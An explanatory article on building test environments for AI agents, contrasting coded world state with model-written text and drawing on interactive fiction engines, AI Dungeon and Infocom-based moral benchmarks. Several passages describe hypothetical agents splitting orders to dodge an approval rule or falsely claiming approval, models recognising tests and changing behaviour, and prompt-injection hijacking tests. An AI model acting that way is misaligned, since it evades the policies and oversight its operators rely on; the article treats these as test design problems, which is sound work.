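# Separating World-State Rules from Generated Text in Test Environments for AI Agents

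## What does it mean to separate a test world's rules from its text?

A test environment for an AI agent is a simulated workplace that researchers use to find out what an AI system does when it can act as well as talk. It may have an inbox, a bank account, a list of suppliers and a few colleagues. Each time the system acts, the environment has to work out what changed, such as money leaving the account and an order being created. It also has to produce the text that the system reads next, such as a confirmation or a supplier's reply. Ordinary program code can do both jobs, and so can a language model, the kind of AI that writes by predicting how a text continues. Developers can also divide the work, so that code keeps the facts and applies the rules while a language model writes the text.

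Developers have built tests in all of these ways. The choice matters because a verdict such as "the agent spent money without permission" depends on knowing what happened in the simulated world.

### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that pursues goals, often set by a user in plain language, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the most basic agent as a loop in which a language model repeatedly calls tools, guided by the task and the results of earlier rounds.

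A tool is a function that developers make available to the model, such as one that sends an email or places an order. A tool call is a short structured message that names the function and fills in the details, such as "place an order, item laptop, quantity six". The model only writes this message. A surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model therefore gets information about its surroundings only through these results. If a call to check the balance returns "10,000 euros", the model can't tell whether a bank, a database or another language model produced the figure, which is why a simulation can stand in for a workplace.

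A stand-in lets researchers test agents without risking real harm or needing access to closed systems. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but cannot stop an email that has already been sent or a payment that has already cleared. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *OccuBench*, a benchmark of 100 professional scenarios, that work such as customs processing or emergency triage runs on closed company systems, which outsiders cannot use for experiments.

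When an agent's commands actually run, testers confine them to a sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines a sandbox as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running tests, stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, separates the tool call from the work it triggers, such as a shell command. The main test program handles the call, while the work often has to run in isolation.

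A sandbox limits how far the consequences of an action can reach, but it doesn't determine what they are. An isolated Linux machine deletes a file just as any other Linux machine would, but it doesn't come with a bank, a laptop supplier or a manager, so developers have to create those in code or in generated text. A world made entirely of generated text hardly needs a sandbox, because when the agent deletes the customer database, for example, nothing runs and a language model just writes that the database is gone.

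### State, rule and observation

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and grades its output. For agents, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent says at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

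Suppose a purchasing agent has a budget of 10,000 euros, and company policy requires a manager's approval for spending more than 5,000 euros with one supplier in one day. The office needs six laptops at 1,200 euros each. The total of 7,200 euros is within the budget but needs approval. To avoid waiting, the agent could place two orders of three laptops, each for 3,600 euros. Each order is under the threshold, but the policy counts the day's total, so placing both without approval violates it.

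This is all ordinary. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) includes a sample expense procedure with a 250-dollar threshold and a manager's approval. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, treats splitting a payment to stay under a limit as a form of evasion.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe such worlds with two functions. Apart from a term for outside inputs such as the clock, they are:

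s′ = T(s, a)

o = O(s, a)

Here, s is the world state, the stored facts of the simulated world at one moment, such as balances, files, messages and locations. The agent's action is a, and the transition rule T takes the present state and the action and gives the next state, s′. In the second line, the function O takes the same present state and action and gives the observation o, which is what the agent sees after acting, such as a tool result or an email.

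Before the agent acts, s contains a balance of 10,000 euros, no orders and no approvals. The agent orders six laptops. If T lets the order through, s′ contains a balance of 2,800 euros and one order for 7,200, and O returns a confirmation. If T enforces the approval policy, s′ is the same as s, and O returns a refusal. The clock matters because code can't total a day's spending without the date. When the state, the action and the outside inputs are fixed, Liu and colleagues' two functions give the same result every time.

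Designers can choose, rule by rule, whether T enforces the policy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, enforces some rules and leaves others unenforced. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, the code returns an error. But the airline's baggage allowances appear only in a written policy, and the software accepts the wrong number of paid bags. Safety tests often need unenforced rules, because if the code makes a violation impossible, testers can see an agent try to overspend but never succeed.

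A test world's state can also change long before the text shows it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The command may return nothing informative, but if the agent tries to read the file many turns later, the world has to return an error. A simulator that only rereads old observations may find no trace of the deletion.

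### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can do three different jobs in a test world, and descriptions of "simulated environments" often fail to distinguish them. It can decide what an action changes, which is the job of T. It can describe the result, which is the job of O. The component that turns state into text is called the narrator, whether it is a model or a set of coded templates. The model can also play the people in the world, such as the customer, the supplier, and the manager.

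*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a single model for all of this. One prompt makes the model act as the tools, and another, which includes a persona, makes it act as the user. When it acts as the tools, the model determines a change by describing it, because the change exists only in the text it writes. In τ-bench, the model plays only the customer. It doesn't receive the agent's exchanges with the database, and it can change the database only by talking to the agent.

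When a simulated manager writes "go ahead", the message is both text for the agent to read and a decision about what the agent may do next. The test world needs a way to either record that decision as a fact or treat the message as text that changes nothing in the world's state.

### Four designs

In a fully generated environment such as OccuBench, a language model invents the observations, and no record of the state exists apart from the conversation. OccuBench's designers give the simulating model behavioural rules, a list of tools, a starting state and notes on each field of that state, for instance that remaining inventory goes down after each booking. From then on the state exists only implicitly, in the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once), and anything the model writes can change the simulated world. Liu and colleagues describe such a simulator in terms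 of probability, as having a history that supports a range of beliefs about the current state.

Safety audits use this design too. The auditor is a model that runs the test by playing the user, the tools or both. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor can make up tools, and it generates the environment in real time as the target model (the one under test) acts. Meridian Labs' auditing program, *Inspect Petri*, also simulates tools. Hu and colleagues argue that simulation by a language model lets people build environments through configuration instead of engineering, and that it works in any field the model understands.

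The next design, Long and colleagues' Trace2Env, still uses a model to work out the result of each action, but it stores three things explicitly: a fixed "worldbook" of how the environment behaves, drawn from recordings of the real system; the current state of the run; and a log of earlier turns. For each action, the model proposes a list of state changes and an observation. A program then tries the changes on a copy of the state, checks them against the known constraints, and either commits or rejects the proposal.

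The model still works out what happened, even though this can look like a division between code and text. In the laptop case, the model itself would subtract 7,200 from 10,000. The checking program might reject a negative balance, but it would not necessarily reject an incorrect balance of 3,800 unless one of its rules covered the subtraction. A cruder version with no checking program would let the model rewrite its own notes without restriction.

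In a split environment, code alone changes the state, and a language model writes some or all of the text. In τ-bench, for example, Python functions change the database and a model plays the customer. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, is closer to the purchasing example. The program tracks cash and stock and calculates each day's sales, while GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' emails using facts about real suppliers from a web search. The agent orders goods by emailing the products, quantities, delivery address and account number, so free text has to be converted into an entry in the stock record. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor in which the agent also has to negotiate and some suppliers are adversarial, so more of the important business happens in conversation.

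Vending-Bench also shows that a model can supply facts about the world even when the rules are kept separate from the text. For each product, GPT-4o makes up a reference price, a base level of sales and a figure for how strongly buyers react to price. The program stores these numbers and uses them from then on. They are committed facts, meaning details that a model generated once and that everything afterwards must be consistent with.

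A fully coded environment has no language model in it besides the agent. Code computes the state and produces every observation, using templates or emails that the developers wrote beforehand. One example is AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent working with email, banking and travel tools. Its developers must store both the facts and all the wording that the agent could see, and a question they didn't foresee gets an error or a stock reply.

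Published safety benchmarks mostly use real or structured tools. Li and colleagues' survey, which runs to March 2026, classifies 34 of its 40 benchmarks as using such tools in isolated settings and only one, ToolEmu, as using a language model to emulate them. Developers also mix approaches across tasks. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a framework for phone agents, mainly uses coded sandboxes where state changes are well defined and reproducible, and adds model-simulated environments for the many less common interactions that have no suitable fixed implementation. It therefore uses the two approaches in separate worlds, whereas a split environment combines them in one.

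### Was approval given?

Suppose the purchasing agent emailed the manager, received a reply and bought the six laptops. A tester wants to know whether the manager approved.

| Design | Where the tester looks | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | The transcript | A passage in which the manager seems to agree |
| Generated, with a written record | The model's record of the state | An approval entry that the model proposed and any checking program accepted |
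| Split | The approvals list in the database | An entry that a coded rule created, whatever the emails say |
| Fully coded | The approvals list in the database | An entry that a coded rule created, with an email from the same code to match |

The meaning of a missing entry depends on the test world. Trace2Env treats a gap in its record as unknown, so an empty approval field there would leave open whether approval was given. In a split or coded world whose approvals list is complete by design, an empty list means that no approval was given. The split world therefore needs a way to add approvals to the list. One way is to give the model-played manager its own approval function, so that the manager's decision goes through T just as the agent's orders do. If the manager then wrote "fine by me" without calling the function, the list would stay the same.

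The coded manager never has this problem, but it can't hold much of a conversation. For example, an agent might ask whether it could buy three laptops today and three tomorrow, which the policy's wording allows. A manager played by a model could answer sensibly, but a coded one could do so only if a developer had anticipated the question.

All of this assumes that the designers chose to store approvals, since code can check only the facts that the world keeps. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own test. An agent can return a customer's item without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires and still get full marks, because the final database is the same either way. Likewise, a purchasing world that stored only money and orders would end with 2,800 euros and six laptops whether or not the manager had agreed.

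### Consistency, realism and seams

The first reason to separate rules from text is consistency. If the balance was 2,800 euros on Monday and the agent has bought nothing since, both the tool result and the accountant's email should show 2,800 on Tuesday. State drift is the gradual loss or contradiction of earlier facts, and it can leave a tester unable to tell whether a broken rule was the agent's error or a fault in the test world.

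Realism may be a reason to use generated text. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* requires only reasonable and consistent feedback, not a perfect reproduction of the real world, but its purpose is to train agents. A safety test must also account for how the agent interprets its surroundings. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) notes that some frontier systems can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour accordingly. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the system voices it. An agent might recognise a test from stilted template emails or from a bank balance that changes without explanation.

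Separating the rules from the generated text also creates seams, which are points where the two disagree or where neither settles what is true. Suppose the agent tells a model-played accounts clerk that the manager approved the laptops by phone, and the clerk writes back, "Noted, thanks," but the approvals list is still empty. The agent may have lied to get around the policy, or it may have misread an earlier email and taken the clerk's reply as confirmation, and the tester can't determine which from the database.

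## How do interactive fiction engines keep the world apart from the telling?

Interactive fiction is a type of computer game played entirely in text. The player types a short command such as "take lamp", and the program works out the result in a simulated world and describes it in prose. Will Crowther and Don Woods wrote the first one, *Adventure*, in 1976, and Infocom sold such games to a mass market in the early 1980s. Like an agent in a test environment, the player knows the world only through the text the program returns.

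Classic text adventures are fully coded environments, and their designers have had decades to learn how far they can separate the rules from the prose and what the drawbacks are.

### From a typed command to "Taken."

TADS 3 and Inform 7 are two of the main systems for writing interactive fiction. As Eve explains in *The Command Execution Cycle*, when a player types "take red ball", TADS 3 splits the command into words and matches them to a known sentence pattern, which identifies the action as taking. It then lists every object that fits the description and is in scope, which roughly means the player can refer to it at that moment. If several fit equally well, it prompts the player to choose one. If none fits, it prints a message that the player sees no red ball here. If the command contains a word such as "vermilion" that describes nothing anywhere in the game, TADS 3 prints an error message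 before it searches for objects.

The TADS documentation warns programmers not to use facts the player doesn't know when choosing which object a command refers to. If the player is carrying several keys and types "unlock door with key", the program shouldn't pick the right one just because the code records which key fits. Once the player has opened the door with a particular key, the program may assume that key from then on. The code that compares the possible objects must also never change the world, because the parser (the part that interprets commands) can run it several times for one command.

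The program now has an action and an object. Inform 7's *How actions are processed* describes three kinds of rule that apply next. "Check" rules test whether the action makes sense, "carry out" rules perform it, and "report" rules show the player a description of what happened.

Inform's own source code has ten check rules for taking. Nine can stop the action and print a refusal, for instance because the object belongs to someone else, is fixed in place, or would exceed the character's carrying limit. The tenth looks for a holdall when the character's hands are full and puts something into it to make room. If nothing stops the action, two lines of code in the carry-out stage give the object to the character and, if the character is the player's, mark the object as handled. Then a report rule prints "Taken."

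The carry-out stage changes the object tree, in which everything in the game has a place inside or on something else. Taking the ball moves it from the room to the player's character. In *Curveship's Automatic Narrative Style*, Montfort gives the example of an apple in a sack. If a thief takes the sack, the apple goes with it, without a separate rule for apples.

Inform's check and carry-out stages compute the transition rule T. The report stage and the refusals that the check rules print belong to the observation function O. The same check rules apply to other characters, but they print refusals only when the player's character is acting. Inform can also carry out an action silently, which changes the world without printing a report.

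Taking is the only action in Inform's standard rules that can put an object into a character's hands. "Remove" exists mostly to supply well-phrased refusals, and Inform converts it to taking whenever the request is sensible. The source code includes advice for authors to attach their own rules to taking, because a rule about removing a key wouldn't apply to a player who typed "take key". A purchasing test has the same problem if an agent can spend money through an order form, a refund tool and a supplier's payment link. Attaching an approval rule to a single spending function, rather than to the order form alone, would cover all three.

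### Rules that also write prose

In Inform 7, only convention separates changing the world from describing it. *Guidelines on how to write rules about actions* recommends that authors write carry-out rules that print nothing and report rules that change nothing, but the software enforces neither. The same page lists six rules, each from a different stage of processing, any of which would end the game when the player picks up a land mine.

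Inform's own code makes exceptions too. The command that lists the character's possessions prints the list during the carry-out stage, because the action does nothing else. The holdall rule moves an object while Inform is still checking whether the player can take something else.

TADS 3 goes further in mixing the two. In sample code from TADS's *Controlling the Action*, one routine prints that the character takes the object and then moves the object. If a programmer left out the second line, the player would read that the character had taken the object while it stayed where it was. This is the same kind of fault as the accounts clerk writing "Noted, thanks" while the approvals list stays empty, so hand-written code can produce such mismatches too. An alternative library, documented in TADS's *Action Results*, gives reporting its own stage.

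Nick Montfort, a researcher and author of interactive fiction, wrote in *Curveship* (2009) that the leading systems, including TADS 3 and Inform 7, had two main modules, a parser and a module that handled both simulation and narration. In *Generating Narrative Variation in Interactive Fiction* (2007), he had called Inform 7 a partial exception, since an author could write a rule that put "Ms" before the name of every woman in the game. But Inform 7 kept no independent record of events, so a game couldn't go back and describe two events together or tell them out of order.

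### One story, two tellings

Literary theorists distinguished the story, which is what happens, from the discourse, which is how someone tells it, long before programmers did. Montfort illustrates the difference with five events: a king dies, the queen grieves, the queen dies, a clown usurps the throne, and a jester laughs. The plainest telling states each event separately, in that order. Montfort's alternative is "The king and queen died. The jester laughed — after the clown usurped the throne."

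The alternative covers both deaths in a single statement, which theorists call a change of frequency. It leaves out the queen's grief, which is an extreme change of speed. It also mentions the laughter before the usurpation that apparently caused it, which is a change of order. The queen still grieved in the story, and a program that stored the five events could answer a question about her grief.

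In the laptop example, an accountant's email could likewise give the total of 7,200 euros without mentioning that the agent had split it into two orders. The email would be incomplete but consistent with the stored facts. If it gave the total as 6,200 euros, it would contradict them. A tester can tell an omission from a contradiction only if the facts are stored outside the email.

### Curveship

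Montfort built Curveship, an interactive fiction system released as free software in 2011, to let authors change how a story is told without changing the story itself. Its Simulator decides what happens in the world and is the only module that updates the world models. A test environment that separates world rules from generated text could adopt the same restriction. Curveship's Narrator, renamed the Teller in the released version, produces the text from a world model and a plan for narrating.

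One of the games that came with Curveship is a version of *Adventure* with a dial on the lamp. When the player turns the dial to "retrograde", the game recounts recent events backwards, changing tenses to suit. The dial's position is the only thing in the cave that changes.

Telling events in a new order requires a record of them, and Curveship stores each action in about as much detail as it stores each object. Montfort's example entry, for opening a grate, records the character, the grate, the force used, the old and new values, the command that caused the action and the time. It also lists five preconditions, including that the grate is closed, unlocked and within the character's reach, and one postcondition, that the grate is open. If the player tries to open the grate again, the entry records which preconditions failed, and the player reads that the grate was already open.

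Curveship also distinguishes an action that fails from one that a character refuses. A failed action is still an attempt and can have consequences in the simulated world, while a refused action never starts. In another sample game, the player can tell an operagoer to drop a cloak on the floor, and the operagoer refuses because the floor is no place for a smart cloak. Safety testers need the same distinction because an agent that submits an unauthorised payment and gets an error has behaved very differently from one that decides not to submit it, although the bank balance is the same in both cases.

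In Curveship, the Narrator works from what one character knows rather than reading the simulation directly, an arrangement narrative theorists call focalization. Each character has a "concept", a private model of the world based on what the character knew at the start and has perceived since. Concepts are nearly always incomplete and can be wrong. To tell the story as an all-knowing narrator would, Curveship uses the concept of a special character called Cosmos, which contains everything.

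Montfort demonstrated this in 2007 by having an earlier version of the system recount the same ten turns of a modified *Adventure*, once from the adventurer's perspective and once from the pirate's. In the first account, the adventurer picks up keys and a lamp in a building, walks down a valley, unlocks a grate and climbs through it. The pirate spends all ten turns standing at the end of a road and waving. In the pirate's account, the adventurer goes into the building, comes out and leaves for the valley, and then a dwarf arrives. Only this account mentions the dwarf, and it leaves out the keys and the grate.

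At that stage characters could lack information but not hold false beliefs, because the program updated their knowledge only from what had happened. The 2011 release let authors give characters false beliefs. In both versions, a character's beliefs could change the simulated world only through that character's actions.

This matters for simulated workplaces because most test worlds include people who know different things. In the laptop case, the accounts clerk might not have heard that the manager refused the purchase. Working from a private, outdated list of approvals, the clerk could tell the agent in good faith that everything was in order. The database would still contain the refusal, and the tester would know that the clerk's error was a deliberate part of the test.

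Curveship doesn't completely separate the world from the telling. Game authors write sentences with slots for the parts that vary, such as who is acting and the tense of the verb, and Montfort allowed them to "cheat" by mentioning things that the simulation doesn't contain. For example, the opening of *Adventure* describes a road, a small brick building and a stream. An author can have the program record that the stream has been mentioned, so that "a small stream" becomes "the small stream" the next time, without creating a stream in the simulated world. A player may then try to drink from a stream that exists only in the text.

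### What the reader can work out

A reader may not understand what is going on even when the program keeps good records. Digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin describes three ways a program's surface can relate to its workings.

The best known is the Eliza effect. Eliza, a program from the mid-1960s, imitated a therapist, mostly by finding keywords in what a person typed and turning parts of the sentence into a question. Wardrip-Fruin recounts in *Three Play Effects* that many users assumed something very complex must be behind it. That impression faded as people played, because those who typed odd things soon got odd answers. In *EP 8.1*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) argues that the only way to preserve the illusion is to severely restrict what the user can do.

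If the test world stores nothing when the accounts clerk writes "Noted, thanks", the reply produces an Eliza effect. A modern language model keeps up a conversation far better than Eliza did, so an agent might exchange many emails with the clerk before anything seemed wrong. The agent is more likely to notice the problem when it looks up the approval in the database.

Wardrip-Fruin named the opposite case after Tale-Spin, a story generator that James Meehan completed in 1976. In one of its stories, a hungry bear called Arthur asks a bird called George where to find honey. The program works through what would happen if Arthur believed various things, finds no advantage for George in any of them, and has George lie. None of this reasoning appears in the finished story. Tale-Spin separated the simulation from the prose decades before Curveship, using a program called Mumble to put its results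 into English, but this separation did not make the simulation visible to the reader.

Wardrip-Fruin's *Reading Digital Literature* also describes a story from an early version in which Henry Ant falls into a river and drowns while his good friend Bill Bird sits on the bank. Meehan's movement rules didn't yet make nearby characters notice when someone arrived, so Bill didn't know Henry was there, though his inaction looks heartless. Testers could misjudge an agent in a similar way. If the code counts a day's spending but no tool or message shows the total, an agent that exceeds the limit may not have known how much its colleagues had already spent.

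In the SimCity effect, players learn how the system works by playing. The maps in *SimCity*, Will Wright's 1989 city-building game, show traffic, pollution and empty districts, which correspond to quantities in the simulation. Players start with ordinary assumptions about cities and correct them by trying things and seeing what happens.

This seems the best model for the parts of a safety test that an agent is supposed to understand. If an order reduces the balance to 2,800 euros, the agent should be able to learn this from each of the bank tool, the accountant and the next failed payment. An agent that overspends after seeing all three has much less excuse.

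### When the plot has to survive the player

The engines described so far let the player wander. Some research systems also try to keep a planned story on course. One is Mimesis, which R. Michael Young and colleagues developed at North Carolina State University. It starts with a story plan that records which later events depend on which facts. When a player tries something that would make one of those facts false, Mimesis can either accommodate the action, by letting it succeed and planning a different route through the story, or intervene, by making it fail. For example, if a guard must be alive in the last scene and the player shoots at the guard, Mimesis might intervene by making the gun jam.

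Safety testers also need to keep a planned scenario on course. A test of whether an agent will spend without permission is wasted if the agent immediately asks for permission and gets it. The tester could accommodate the request, perhaps by having the manager approve only four laptops, or intervene, for example by making the email server fail whenever the agent writes to the manager.

Both keep the test going, but the email failure affects how to interpret a violation, because going ahead after three unanswered requests is easier to excuse than going ahead without asking. In a game, the plot is enough to explain a jammed gun, but a test log should record that the failure was staged and when it began.

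### What the authors have to write

All of this takes a lot of work, and players still run into the limits quickly. TADS 3 recognises verbs such as "break", "clean", "jump over" and "pour", but according to its documentation, the standard responses only say that the action is impossible or has no effect. The game's author has to write any better response, and the documentation describes this customisation as a substantial part of writing a game. Montfort notes that a player can buy food in an automat but can't expect a useful reply to "donate my organs to science".

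Some ordinary things are hard to simulate. Montfort mentions rope, which can stretch across two locations; fire, which interacts with anything flammable; and liquids, which a character can divide or pour over other things. The equivalents in an office might be a verbal agreement, a half-finished negotiation or a rumour, all of which are harder to record in a database than an order for six laptops.

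Writing the prose takes even more work than writing the rules. Inform's code for taking an object contains a dozen written messages and only two lines that change the world. Programs can generate sentences from abstract descriptions of their grammar and meaning, which would allow far more variation. But Montfort estimated that authors would need perhaps a hundred times the effort to get the same text. Curveship's sentences with slots were a compromise between variation and effort. Language models have since made fluent text easy to produce, and AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a model writes the replies, accepts practically anything a player types.

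### Testing agents in Infocom's games

A coded world can also record when a player does something wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, turned 25 Infocom games into a test of whether AI agents behave morally while trying to win. They worked from Infocom's recently resurfaced original source code. Graduate and undergraduate students learned its programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines and marking those that corresponded to morally significant events.

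Each label says whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from one to three. Murder scores three and theft two. A failed attempt scores one point less than the completed act, with a minimum of one, so attempted theft scores one. After every action, the environment reports any labels that apply. The game's code determined the consequences of each action, so the researchers didn't have to guess them.

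Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the games' scores were a poor guide to good behaviour. In walkthroughs written by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. A tester who looked only at the score would have counted these actions as successes. The researchers then added a language model that judged the morality of possible actions to a game-playing agent, and the agent behaved less immorally without making less progress.

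The labels cover only what Infocom's programmers anticipated. If an agent types a threat that the parser doesn't understand, the agent gets an error message, and the threat has no label because no line of code handles it. The narrow range of commands also held agents back. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which used the games to compare agents with different simulated personalities, added a program to suggest actions that were likely to be valid. Even so, it reported main results for only 15 of the 25 games, because in the other ten the agents failed to score in over 90% of attempts.

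*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), the most direct successor, uses the same games and moral labels to test newer language models. It replaces the games' scores with checkpoints along the main story and gives each model up to 500 steps per game. Each model plays both with and without Infocom's official hint booklets. GPT-5 did best, completing an average of 37.8% of the checkpoints without the hints and 70.0% with them.

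The harm score adds up the seriousness of all the harmful actions in a game and averages the totals across games. The scores are hard to compare on their own because a model that gets further has more opportunities to do harm, and some puzzles reward harm. But Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress without hints (31.2% and 30.9%), so progress can't explain much of the difference between their harm scores of 30.4 and 18.7.

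It is less clear what we can infer from the difference about how either model would behave at work. The games are plainly fiction, and the models could try something terrible and then undo it by returning to an earlier point. The progress figures are also from 2025, and models have improved since. In 2026 the blogger derekjames reported in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that this model had solved a homemade ten-room adventure whose hardest puzzle was a rotating room.

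TextQuests also gave its models the full history of each game, which could exceed 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), but they still made mistakes about earlier events. In *Zork I*, models looked for a matchbook in the Studio as if they had dropped it there, when they had actually dropped it in the Atlantis Room. Phan and colleagues could attribute this mistake to the models because the game had kept track of the matchbook.

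## What goes wrong when one model both decides and describes?

AI Dungeon, which Latitude released in 2019, uses almost none of the machinery of classic interactive fiction. *IVIE* (Vaucher, Silveira and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design, in which the program adds whatever the player types to the conversation so far and has a language model continue the text. AI Dungeon is therefore a fully generated environment with a human in place of the AI agent.

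### A world made of recent text

Let h be the part of the transcript that fits into the model's context window, and a the player's latest input. AI Dungeon's basic design then comes down to one line:

x ~ P(x | h, a)

The model draws the next passage, x, at random from the continuations to which it assigns high probability after h and a. P replaces both the transition rule T and the observation function O. The program has no state s to read and stores no s′. It adds x to the transcript, and whatever x implies counts as true until a later passage implies something else.

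The model forgets because old passages drop out of h as the story grows and can no longer affect x. Vaucher and colleagues give the example of a golden key that appears on turn 5 and is gone from the model's account by turn 25. By then, the model may also contradict its earlier text about whether the door was ever locked.

A model can contradict a fact that is still in its context window. *COTTAGE* (Dong, 2023) reproduces a game of AI Dungeon in which the player uses up all the bullets, shoots again, and the gun fires. A coded game would check whether the number of bullets was zero. In AI Dungeon, a sentence saying the gun is empty only makes a shot less likely, and the many stories in the training data where pulling a trigger fires a gun probably make one more likely.

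Other facts don't exist until someone asks about them. Ian Bicking, a programmer who built a text adventure called Intra, gives the example of a mysterious sound behind a door. The model decides what made the sound only when the player opens the door. Without a stored map, the model also makes up places as they are needed, so a corridor can lead to the kitchen on the way out and to a cellar on the way back. Vaucher and colleagues, summarising user tests that Yong and Mitchell published in 2023, list objects that vanished and reappeared, characters who contradicted themselves, and game rules that became inconsistent as the context filled up.

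Impossible actions succeed because nothing checks them. Inform applies ten check rules before a lamp changes hands, but in AI Dungeon an action fails only if the model happens to write that it fails. *STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia et al., 2025) mentions players who could suddenly fly, or could kill the villain at the start of the story.

Finally, the player's own sentences become part of h, and the design has no rule for distinguishing attempts from established facts. Bicking's example is "I gloat after disarming my opponent". The sentence presupposes that the opponent has lost the weapon, and the most likely continuation does too. Bicking complains that such games turn into steering the story until success is the only fitting next event. A purchasing agent could do the same unintentionally. If it wrote "Thanks for approving the laptops this morning" to a generated manager, the claimed approval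 would enter the transcript, and the manager's reply might well confirm it.

### More memory, then an engine

Latitude's first remedies improved the text sent to the model. In the version of AI Dungeon described in Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, players could write important details in a Memory field, which the program placed at the beginning of that text. According to the guide, the model won't always refer to these details or repeat them correctly.

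The game now sends the model a longer context each turn, which includes instructions, Plot Essentials (the new name for Memory), a story summary and the player's last action, according to AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*. The program adds new memories to the summary and periodically has another model condense it, while a Memory Bank retrieves specific details, according to AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?*.

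These measures help with forgetting, but they don't change the formula. A summary that mentions the empty gun makes a shot less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a model that condenses the story may omit the gun. Latitude still publishes a guide, AI Dungeon's *How do I manage my Context?*, for players whose stories become incoherent or lose important details.

In April 2026 the company went further and launched Voyage, a separate platform for role-playing games. Latitude's *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming* says the platform has a deterministic "World Engine" that enforces rules and tracks health, inventory, currency, geography and relationships over thousands of turns. The announcement contrasts this with the "agreeable improvisation" of most AI systems, and mentions five years of work and six prototype engines. The press release gives no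 measurements, so it can't establish how well the engine works. Still, Latitude has perhaps the longest experience of letting a model run the whole world, and it has chosen to manage the state outside the model.

### Repairs that leave something to the model

Researchers have tried simpler fixes. Dong's system, COTTAGE, stores locations, items and characters in Python. After a model writes a passage, the system uses a second prompt to check it against the stored facts about the player's surroundings, and regenerates the passage if they conflict. The model then writes code to update the stored facts. Dong played five games with each version and counted the consistent replies to ordinary commands and to commands meant to cause a contradiction.

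| Version | Consistent replies, ordinary commands | Consistent replies, hostile commands |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT acting as the game | 92% | 40% |
| COTTAGE without updates to the record | 100% | 53% |
| COTTAGE, also inventing rules for new commands | 100% | 60% |
| COTTAGE | 100% | 86% |
| Hand-coded game | 100% | 92% |

Dong was the only judge and calls the results preliminary, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact percentages. Still, the table suggests that ordinary play is a poor test, because every version does well until someone tries to break it. Allowing players to invent actions also lowered COTTAGE's score by 26 points.

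Dong's checker can miss contradictions and flag valid actions. In one of Dong's success stories, a player burned a cloak to ashes and then tried to pick it up. The checker rejected a passage that described soft, luxurious fabric. In the model's next attempt, the player picked up charred fabric with burnt symbols around the collar, and the checker accepted it, although the record described the cloak as a pile of ashes. In another game, the checker flagged an error when a player put down a wand they had just picked up.

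COTTAGE examines the text after the model has written it. In another approach, the model chooses a coded change to the world and code carries it out. Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024) did this with a model that ran a tabletop role-playing game, *Jim Henson's Labyrinth*. Spendlove and Kline's *An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation* explains that the model could include calls to outside functions in its replies, and that those functions updated the game state directly. Code can then roll the dice or take an item out of an inventory, so the model can't alter the arithmetic, but it can still call the wrong function or fail to call one.

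Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, point out that earlier assessments of the *Labyrinth* system used only sessions simulated by language models. They tested their own related system, PAYADOR, with eight human players. After each free-text command, a model picks from three coded changes: moving an item, unblocking a location and moving the player. Code checks each proposed change before carrying it out.

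All eight players finished both short scenarios. In one, a prisoner sits in a cell that opens when the player solves a riddle. The model accepted wrong answers from two players, even though its prompt contained the right one. The cell existed and the model had proposed a permitted change, so the checks let the change through.

Vaucher and colleagues had the same trouble with IVIE, which builds on PAYADOR and also generates the game worlds. IVIE's code checks that players can reach every location and complete the objective. No player in the 16 test worlds got stranded, although in two worlds an item that the player needed had no location. But in three worlds, players got past a puzzle by claiming to have solved it, for instance by typing "I solve the puzzle". In another game, a player repeatedly asked a character for an item in the right way, but the model never proposed the transfer.

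In both systems, code could check that there was a door to open, but a model decided whether the player had earned the right to open it. A test environment for purchasing would have the same weakness if code checked that an approval named a real manager and a real order, but a model judged whether the manager's emails gave approval.

Bicking's Intra handles players' claims before anything happens in the game, by having a model rewrite the player's input as speech or as an attempt. If the player types that two characters, Marta and Ama, get into a disagreement, the game receives only an attempt to provoke one. A separate prompt then has the model answer a list of questions, including whether the action is possible, what success and failure would look like, and how hard it is. The prompt also includes a dice roll, which the model may use or ignore.

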